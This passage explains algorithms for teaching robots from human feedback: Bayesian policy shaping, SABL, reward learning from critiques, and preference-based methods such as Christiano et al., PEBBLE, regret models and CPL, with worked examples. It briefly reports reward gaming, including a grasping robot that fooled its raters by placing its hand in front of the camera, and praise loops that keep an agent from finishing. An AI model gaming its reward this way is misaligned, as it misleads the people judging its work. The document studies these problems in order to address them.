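Comparing the algorithms requires further controls. Both should spread credit over the same period, use the same features, receive signals of the same sizes and treat silence the same way. The TurtleBot results partly reflect differences in the credit period and the size of the signals. The teachers should be people who do not know which algorithm they are training. Each algorithm should also run with and without reusing stored signals. If people judge the current policy, reusing old signals should hurt learning more as the robot's behaviour moves further from what it was when people gave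 those signals.

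## The judgement as uncertain evidence about what the teacher wants

TAMER and COACH use the teacher's signal as a number, so a "bad" counts the same from a careful teacher as from a careless one. The robot can instead treat the signal as evidence about what the teacher wants, which it cannot observe. What the teacher wants affects how likely each label is, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possibility after seeing the label.

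Suppose the robot considers T equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher's labels are correct 80 percent of the time. After one "bad",

P(T is right) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2.

A later "good" would bring the probability back to 0.5, so one slip of the finger does no lasting harm.

To apply the rule, the designer has to list what the teacher might want and supply a likelihood, a formula for how probable each label would be in each case. The list can contain actions, so that the robot works out which carry is right, or reward functions, so that it works out how much the teacher cares about keeping the cup low and keeping it level.

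### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), apply the rule to actions in an algorithm called Advise. Its one setting is the teacher's consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ(a) be the number of "right" labels for action a in the current state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the robot judges each action separately, the probability that a is right is

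C^Δ(a) / (C^Δ(a) + (1 − C)^Δ(a)).

With C = 0.8 and Δ = −1, this formula gives the 0.2 from above. If only one action can be right, a label for one carry also changes the probabilities of the others, and the probability that action a is right becomes proportional to C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions). The cup example then works out as follows.

| Latest label | L | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
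| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Bad" for T | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| "Bad" for H | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| "Good" for L | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the teacher now called L "bad" by mistake, its probability would fall to 0.67, still four times that of either rival.

Advise can be combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the robot also receives rewards from its task. The robot's own experience gives each action a probability of being best, and Advise multiplies this by the probability from the labels. If experience gives T a probability of 0.6 and the other two actions 0.2 each, one "bad" for T lowers it to 0.27 and raises the others to 0.36. The labels are never added to the reward, so the robot has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions just to collect praise.

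Each "right" label adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds that the action is right, and each "wrong" label subtracts it, where C is the teacher's reliability. A label from a teacher with C = 0.8 therefore counts for about seven labels from a teacher with C = 0.55. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels this way turns them into values after all. In a sense it does, but the teacher's reliability determines the size of each step, so nobody has to choose it by trial and error.

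Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers. Two of these are reward shaping, which adds the number to the task's reward, and action biasing, which adds it only when the agent chooses an action. In the table, 0 is the performance of the same learner without a teacher and 1 is the best possible total score over 300 games.

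| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
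| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

(The paper's table swaps the settings for the second and third teachers, but its text and graphs give them as here.)

Advise did not always outperform the other methods, but it never did much worse than having no teacher. It also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the teacher's true consistency while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. In a further test, they gave Advise wrong values when the true consistency was 0.8. With a value of 0.55, it nearly ignored the labels. With a value of 1, it learned faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the consistency can lead to a poor policy when labels are rare. A robot that treats a mistaken "bad" as certain may stop trying the action and never receive the "good" that would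 correct the mistake.

The likelihood leaves out much of what makes teaching difficult. It attaches each label to the action just performed, so it doesn't allow for a delayed press. It assumes the correct label doesn't depend on the robot's current habits, an assumption that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* disputes. It also treats repeated labels as independent evidence. Ten "bad" labels from a teacher with C = 0.8 put the odds against an action at about a million to one, even if the teacher misunderstood the situation and repeated the same error ten times.

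Advise also keeps a separate count for every state, so it cannot apply feedback from one state to another. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises across states and still treats each label as noisy evidence of an action's true quality. In simulation, their method on average matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

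### What a silent teacher means

Advise learns nothing when the teacher gives no feedback. But many dog trainers give a treat only for a correct response, so silence from them means "wrong". Other teachers speak up only when something goes wrong, so their silence means "right".

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), built an algorithm called SABL around this difference. In their model, the teacher decides whether the action was right and gets this wrong with probability ε. A teacher who thinks it was right stays silent with probability μ⁺, and one who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ⁻. The probabilities of silence are then

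P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose ε = 0.2, there are three equally likely carries, and the teacher does not react when the robot tries T. The meaning of the silence depends on the teacher's habits.

| Teacher | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence if T is right | Silence if T is wrong | Probability that T is right after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
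| Nearly always answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

From the teacher who mostly praises, silence is almost as damning as a "bad", which would lower T to 0.11.

SABL needs the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once spoken labels have shown which action is right in some situations, the robot can check whether the teacher tends to go silent after right or wrong actions there, and apply the pattern elsewhere. For each situation, I-SABL picks the action with the highest value of

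u × (number of "good" − number of "bad") + v × (number of silences).

The weight v is positive if the teacher's silence seems to follow right actions and negative if it seems to follow wrong ones. The algorithm alternates between updating these weights and updating its choice of actions until the choices stop changing.

Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog online to chase rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 places, and the dog had to run in the matching direction out of four. In the first study, 71 people trained at least one dog until they chose to stop. SABL learned all 12 responses in 53 percent of sessions. Two methods that averaged the labels as numbers, one modelled on TAMER, did so in 17 and 19 percent. SABL treated silence as equally likely after right and wrong actions and so learned nothing from it, which means silence does not explain this result. When someone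 pressed more than once for the same action, SABL used only the last press, which let people correct a slip, while the other methods added the presses up.

The second study isolates the value of silence better. With 26 people recruited from dog-training forums as teachers, I-SABL learned everything in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent.

That advantage may be smaller with other teachers. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classify 227 volunteer sessions by how often people responded to right and wrong actions. People mostly praised in 125 sessions, usually responded to both kinds of action in 93, and mostly criticised in only 6. But the researchers had sought out dog trainers. In three later studies with paid online workers, people usually responded to both kinds of action in about 86 percent of sessions, which leaves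 little silence to interpret. The agent's appearance (dog, robot, snake or arrow) made no significant difference. Some people also changed their habits during training, which neither algorithm allows for.

Assuming the wrong feedback habit can prevent an algorithm from identifying the task. In a simulated 15-by-15 grid, a teacher who mostly praised taught an agent to reach a goal and avoid certain obstacles. I-SABL identified the task after 69 steps on average, while SABL took 65 when it had the correct habit and 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL assumed that the teacher mostly criticised, it failed in most runs because it interpreted every silence after a mistake as approval.

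People may not follow instructions about silence either. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people labelled recorded Pac-Man games and were silent about 30 percent of the time. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even with people who had been told that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. But labelling every recorded action "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad", because the recorded play was better than random. The benefit may therefore have come from the recordings rather than from anything the teachers meant.

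### From actions to reward functions

In the grid test, SABL compared 192 possible tasks, each a combination of a goal and a set of obstacles to avoid, so a label in one square affected what the agent believed about every other square. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea from a short list of tasks to a range of reward functions. It originally used demonstrations, on the assumption that people usually choose actions that score well under their own reward function.

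Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), adapted it to good-or-bad labels. For a possible reward function R, let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for R. The two likelihoods are

P("good" | R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

P("bad" | R) = 1 − P("good" | R).

Here α is the teacher's assumed reliability in recognising the best action. At α = 0, the labels carry no information about R. At high α, the teacher almost always calls the best action good and the others bad.

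The four possible teachers from the first cup example show what a label adds. The robot initially assigns each teacher a probability of 0.25, and α is 1.

| Weights (low, level) | Scores of L, H, T | After "bad" for T | After "bad" for H | After "good" for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| −1, 2 | 1, 2, −1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
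| 1, 20 | 21, 20, 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

A "bad" label for T tells the robot almost nothing about which teacher it has, because T is not the best carry for any of these teachers. A "bad" label for H makes the teacher who wants the cup high much less likely, and a "good" label for H makes that teacher the most likely. A "bad" label is therefore most useful when the robot had reason to think the action was good.

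A "bad" judgement usually provides less information than a "good" one. If exactly one of four actions is right and the teacher makes no mistakes, "good" identifies that action and provides 2 bits, while "bad" leaves three candidates and provides 0.42 bits. With nine actions, the figures are 3.17 and 0.17 bits. Cui and Niekum likewise expect "good" labels to be more valuable because most actions in most states are wrong. They did not test a version without the "bad" labels, so their experiments do not measure what those labels contribute.

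With many states and features, the robot cannot list every reward function. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate in full:

1. Start with a random reward function and compute its best policy.
2. Change the rewards slightly and compute the best policy again.
3. Compare how well the old and new rewards explain all the labels so far. If the new ones do better, move to them. If they do worse, move to them with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
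4. Repeat thousands of times.

The chain spends more time at reward functions that explain the labels well, so its samples represent the robot's current belief. Cui and Niekum keep every twentieth sample because neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

The same calculation can include labels for whole runs. MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two likelihoods for single steps and treat a label for the run as a noisy summary of what the teacher thought of each step. The more steps the teacher approved of, the more likely the run is to be labelled "good". In their one example, an agent crossed a forbidden square on the way to its goal. It learned to reach the goal and avoid such squares from a "good" for the run and a "bad" for that step. However, the summary only counts approved steps, so dropping the cup at the end of a long, otherwise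 careful run would barely affect the expected label.

### When several actions are equally good

Suppose L and H are equally good and T is much worse. Cui and Niekum say that a teacher should label every optimal action "good", but their formula makes the probabilities of "good" sum to one across all the actions. Even with a very high α, L and H get 0.5 each, which implies that a perfect teacher would call L "bad" half the time.

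This can mislead the robot. If L receives five "good" labels and H none, a reward function that gives them equal reward has a likelihood of 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, while one that makes L the only good carry has a likelihood close to 1. The robot becomes confident that H is worse, although nobody has criticised it. Labelling H "good" too would fix the problem, since that label is very unlikely under a reward function that strongly favours L. If the likelihood depended only on how far each action falls short of the best action, both carries could get full credit from the start.

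SABL has a stricter version of the same problem because it assumes that each situation has only one right action, so it treats approval of any other action as an error. Griffith and colleagues also used the formula that assumes one right action, and they made that assumption true in their games by adding a small penalty to every optimal action except one.

The study by Cederborg and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They returned to feedback on individual actions and compared 26 people with a simulated teacher that knew one winning way to play and called everything else "bad". On two boards, agents that learned without a teacher averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. With the simulated teacher they averaged 444 and 372, and with people 462 and 413. Agents taught by people scored higher even though the simulated teacher never made a mistake by its own standard. Cederborg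 and colleagues think this may be because people accepted several ways of winning.

*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) objects that SABL expects praise only for the best action, while people also praise actions close to it. In the paper's model, the chance of praise falls gradually with distance from the best action, along a bell curve whose width the algorithm estimates. Forty students used the algorithm to set a lamp to one of ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. It needed 6.0 steps per setting on average, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. When the students picked the levels themselves, they needed 7.9, partly because they overshot and had to compare similar levels. The model still has a single best action, and it requires a measure of distance between actions, which is less obvious for L, H and T than for brightness levels.

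### Choosing which run to show

Several researchers had already asked teachers to criticise a robot's own attempts. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) used such critiques to train a simulated robot that had already learned from demonstrations to intercept a ball. The robot then succeeded more often and moved more efficiently. They argue that people are better at judging a performance than at guessing what feedback an algorithm needs. Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) combined critiques with the agent's own practice in a strategy game, choosing the policy that minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one from the critiques and one from the practice. Their test with ten users gave promising results but revealed difficulties.

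These two methods use the critiques to adjust the policy. Cui and Niekum instead use them to infer the reward function, and their robot also chooses which run to show the teacher. The teacher marks where the run changes from good to bad or back, and each step gets the label of its segment, so two marks on an eight-step run label all eight steps.

The robot chooses the run that it expects to change its belief the most. For a single action, it works out the belief it would have after a "good" and after a "bad", measures how far each is from its current belief, and weights the two distances by how likely each label is:

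gain = P("good") × D(belief after "good", current belief) + P("bad") × D(belief after "bad", current belief).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weights matter because a very surprising label would change the belief a lot, but the teacher will probably never give it. For the four teachers in the table, the expected gain is 0.12 for H, 0.07 for L and 0.06 for T, so the robot should show H, the high carry.

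To estimate the gain from a whole run, the robot adds up the gains from its steps. It assumes that each step gets the label it predicts, then uses that label to estimate the gain from the next step. Later estimates depend on more of these assumed labels, so the robot gives them less weight.

Cui and Niekum generate candidate runs by drawing reward functions from the robot's current belief and having the robot follow the best policy for each. In each run the robot pursues one consistent aim, such as keeping the cup low above all else, so the teacher can see where that aim goes wrong. Comparing every possible run would take too long, since four moves over eight steps give 65,536 sequences. Building a run from the most informative action at each step is quicker, but the robot might go back and forth between two squares, and a person could not make sense of that.

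Cui and Niekum tested their method on 8-by-8 grids with 8 to 48 features, running 100 experiments for each number of features. In one comparison method, the robot showed the teacher randomly chosen runs. In the other, an active method from earlier work, the robot asked for the correct action in the states where its choice was most uncertain. After four rounds of questions, Cui and Niekum's method had produced a better policy than the random runs but a worse one than the earlier active method. After 12 rounds, its policy was almost as good as the active method's overall, and better on the grids with fewer features.

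The method did best when progress was measured against the teacher's effort. An eight-step run needed about two marks, while the active method needed eight answers. But this comparison assumes that one mark takes as much effort as one demonstrated action. To place two marks, a person has to watch the whole run and judge every step, so the real saving could be smaller.

In a second simulated task, a robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. Cui and Niekum used four true reward functions and ran 100 experiments with each. After five rounds, their method had a better policy and less uncertainty about the reward than either method it was compared with. One of the reward functions made several actions equally good, which put the active method at a disadvantage because it could not collect all of them from its demonstrations.

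All of these labels came from an oracle, a program with access to the true reward function and the best policy for it, rather than from a person. To imitate a less reliable teacher, Cui and Niekum added 10, 20 and 40 percent noise to the labels on grids with 16 features. At 40 percent noise, lowering α from 100 improved the results.

In this likelihood, α determines how strongly a mistaken label affects what the robot infers. For the teacher with scores of 3, 2 and 1, α = 100 makes the probability of a "good" for T about e^(−200). If this teacher pressed the wrong button once, the robot would practically rule out the correct reward function. Lowering α prevents this, but also makes the robot less responsive to correct labels. The formula makes mistakes likely mainly between actions of similar value, but a teacher can press the wrong button for any action. SABL accounts for such slips with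 a separate error rate, ε. Its volunteers gave the wrong label about 8.5 percent of the time in a task where the right answer was obvious.

The method also requires a lot of computing. For every step of every candidate run, the robot needs two chains, one for each possible label, and must solve a planning problem for each link in a chain. Ten candidate runs of eight steps, with chains of 10,000 links, would require solving 1.6 million planning problems before the robot could show the teacher a single run. Cui and Niekum planned to look for faster approximations and to test the method with people teaching a real robot.

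## The judgement as a comparison between two segments

A teacher who watches two carries can say which was better without deciding what counts as good. The teacher should keep choosing H over T even if their standard for "good" rises as the robot improves.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. One of their experiments points to another advantage that doesn't depend on human consistency. A program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict those totals. On simulated robots this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, although an exact total contains more information. The researchers think the totals varied too much in size for the reward model to fit them well. On Atari games, where they had limited the size of the rewards, neither kind of feedback was consistently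 better.

### From a choice to a reward function

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. In the version that Christiano and colleagues use, R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards over the two segments. The probability that the teacher prefers the first segment is

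P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If the sums are 1 and 0, the first segment wins with probability 0.73. Sums of 5 and 4 give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

The algorithm fits the reward function to make the teacher's choices as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, this loss is −log P if the teacher chose the first segment and −log(1 − P) if the teacher chose the second. If the rewards sum to 1 for the first segment and 0 for the second, these losses are 0.31 and 1.31. A tie counts as half a choice for each segment.

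Each answer pushes the winner's sum up and the loser's down by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is now the probability that the model gave to the winner. With linear rewards, the update is

w ← w + step size × (1 − P) × (φ(winner) − φ(loser)).

This is the preference perceptron's update, scaled by how surprising the answer was. An answer the model already predicted with near certainty changes almost nothing. The loss also pushes up the reward of every step in the winning segment equally, so one comparison cannot show which moment decided it. The model can learn this only from many segments that overlap in some respects and differ in others.

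Comparisons can also show how much better one behaviour is, if the teacher is sometimes inconsistent. In the first cup example, one possible teacher scored H one point above T, and another scored it 19 points above. The model predicts that the first will choose T in about 27 percent of comparisons and the second almost never, so it takes repeated answers to tell them apart. If the choices are perfectly consistent, larger rewards always fit them better, so the designer has to limit the size of the rewards in some other way.

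People also sometimes press the wrong button when one segment is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a tenth of all answers are random, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. For sums of 1 and 0, the probability falls only from 0.73 to 0.71. The correction matters more for sums of 10 and 0, where choosing the worse segment would otherwise give a loss of 10. With the correction, the loss is about 3, so one mistake has much less influence on the reward model. Later methods are designed specifically to handle corrupted labels.

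### Training from short clips

The system of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time:

1. The robot acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the robot's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as short clips.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the person's comparisons.

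The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person the ones the networks disagree on most. The researchers describe this disagreement as a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

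The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games, and people took three to five seconds to judge a pair. Much shorter clips would have saved little time, because people first had to work out what was happening.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than 700 from a program that knew the true reward. Robots trained on 700 of the program's comparisons nearly matched robots trained on the true reward, and 1,400 comparisons produced slightly better results than the true reward did. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better than the program's because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

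Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games but often did not match ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained on the game's own score with the same algorithm. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

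The backflip mentioned earlier took about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and that the result was less elegant. A reward model learned from clips can also reward behaviour that only looks right. The same source describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

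Christiano and colleagues wrote in one version of their paper's abstract that people had to judge about 0.1 percent of the behaviour, and in another that they had to judge less than 1 percent. The second figure fits their experiments better. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of the 50 million steps in a run. For the backflip, the share is about 1 percent, since 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes and the robot practised for about 70 hours.

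People also have to keep comparing segments while the robot learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Choosing which two trajectories to show

A comparison provides at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2022, *APReL*), so the choice of question matters. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the robot constructs its own questions. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and generates two trajectories whose comparison is expected to remove as much of that distribution as possible, an approach known as volume removal. In a simulated driving task, it learned the desired reward faster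 than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them. The researchers also ran a study with human users.

Volume removal can give its highest possible score to a question that teaches the robot nothing, a flaw that *APReL* describes and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves. For a question with two options, the expected volume removed is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the probability the robot assigns to the person choosing the first option. This is largest when p is 0.5, which is also the value of p when the two trajectories are identical.

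The proposed replacement is information gain, the measure that Cui and Niekum used for single labels. For a comparison it can be written as

gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (teacher's expected uncertainty about the answer).

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. The second is high when the teacher would find the two options hard to tell apart. The table applies both measures to the four possible teachers from the first cup example, assuming each teacher is equally likely and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

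| Question | Forecast that the first wins | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| L or H | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| H or T | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| L or T | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Volume removal would have the robot show the same carry twice. Information gain selects H and T, the pair on which the four teachers' answers differ most clearly, but even this question provides only a third of a bit of information.

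In the same paper, the designer gives each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no question is worth its cost. The paper also proves that, under its model of the teacher, collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of the goal, and it can then ask about what remains unclear.

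Choosing each question takes computing time, and the teacher has to wait. To reduce the waiting, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generate several questions at once. Their methods look for high-scoring questions that also differ from one another, because the highest-scoring ones would be near-copies, and most would be redundant after the first answer. Another limitation is the assumption that the reward is linear. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replace the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

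### PEBBLE and the reuse of old experience

Training a neural network takes many more comparisons than fitting a handful of linear weights. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduces the number in two ways.

First, PEBBLE has the robot explore before anyone gives feedback. A new robot moves almost at random, so a person can learn little from comparing two clips of it. The robot therefore starts by earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited before, measured by the distance to a nearby state in its memory. Its behaviour is then more varied when the teacher begins comparing clips.

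With PEBBLE, the robot also keeps learning from its old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that discard experience after each update, because old reward values become wrong when the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores the experience and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes. Deep COACH could not correct its stored signals this way, but PEBBLE assumes that a preference between two clips stays valid, so only the predicted rewards need updating.

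Lee and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, mostly with a program as the teacher. With 1,400 comparisons on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward. Their updated version of the earlier method did not perform as well as its own learning algorithm given the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched learning from the true reward on six manipulation tasks.

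The researchers then acted as teachers themselves, training a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Another robot, trained on the benchmark's own reward function, got the maximum score while walking on one leg. Training with 200 comparisons instead produced a robot that walked on both. These numbers are encouraging, but the teachers knew the method well and every robot was simulated.

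PEBBLE usually chooses pairs whose predicted probability is close to 0.5. This has the same weakness as volume removal, since two almost identical clips also have a probability near 0.5. The weakness does less harm here because the clips come from the robot's varied experience and nobody optimises them to score well. This rule beat random selection on the four-legged walking task but made no clear difference on the two simpler tasks.

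### Outcomes or decisions

All these methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

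In their model, people prefer the segment with the lower regret, which here means how much the segment's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a state. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to bring the cup to the table. Two clips, each two steps long, begin six steps away. In one the robot moves closer and ends four steps away, and in the other it moves away and ends eight steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regrets are −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, and with the same logistic formula the first clip wins with probability 0.98.

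In general, regret is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. The optimal advantage compares an action with what the best policy would do, whereas the advantage in COACH compares it with the robot's current policy. So under the regret model, a teacher's standard does not change as the robot improves.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best. Comparisons based on summed reward may not, partly because outcomes can depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9 instead of 11. A perfectly consistent teacher who compares outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases.

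Another problem is that adding a constant to every reward may change the best policy without changing the comparisons, because two segments of equal length gain the same amount. With +1 per step instead of −1, the robot with the cup would fall into a praise loop and never reach the table. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episode endings that depended on the robot's behaviour.

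To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online participants, who watched pairs of clips of a delivery van on a grid with a destination, roadblocks, coins and sheep. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people actually made, so regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

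The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when the algorithm learned from small sets of human preferences, but with large sets both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than random driving without it.

The participants in this study had already learned the rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot arm may not know which decision was best. The instructions also affect what people compare. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only the events in a clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which encourages people to compare outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the interface can influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform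 to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea, and notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

Using the wrong model may do less harm than the objection suggests. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people compare decisions but the algorithm treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so a robot that maximises it still acts well. But comparisons determine it only up to a constant, and if the learned constant is too high, the robot could again avoid finishing.

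### Training the policy without a reward model

If comparisons contain information about the optimal advantage, the algorithm may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with a method called CPL, which adjusts the policy directly.

The derivation uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for staying random. A number α sets the size of this bonus. If Q*(s, a) is the total the robot can expect after action a, including later bonuses, the best policy is a softmax:

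π*(a | s) = e^(Q*(s, a)/α) / (sum of e^(Q*(s, b)/α) over all actions b).

Let V*(s) be α times the logarithm of the denominator, which is the value of state s under this policy. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

α log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

The optimal advantage of an action is therefore α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. With cup scores of 3, 2 and 1 and α = 1, the policy chooses L, H and T with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, which are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

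CPL now replaces the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with these advantages. For a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected one σ⁻, let

S(σ) = Σ γ^t α log π(a_t | s_t),

where γ is the discount factor. The loss is

−log [ e^S(σ⁺) / (e^S(σ⁺) + e^S(σ⁻)) ].

With α and γ both equal to 1, the exponentials undo the logarithms, leaving the product of the action probabilities in each segment. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted probability of the teacher's choice is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

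The probabilities in each state must sum to one, which removes the unknown constant. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy for the teacher's reward if the teacher follows the regret model and gives unlimited comparisons.

With limited comparisons, many policies have the same loss. If the two products in the example fell to 0.02 and 0.01, the predicted probability would still be two thirds, but the robot would usually take actions that nobody had compared. To prevent this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.95 for the original policy and 1.79 for the policy with the smaller products.

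CPL was tested on six simulated manipulation tasks, starting from recorded behaviour that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward model first and then trained a policy on it. When the robot received object positions directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images and the same sparse comparisons, CPL and the baseline performed about equally on most tasks. Training on images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with the baseline, and CPL's network was less than a quarter of the size of the baseline's. But a program calculated the preferences from regret, so they followed exactly the rule that CPL assumes teachers use.

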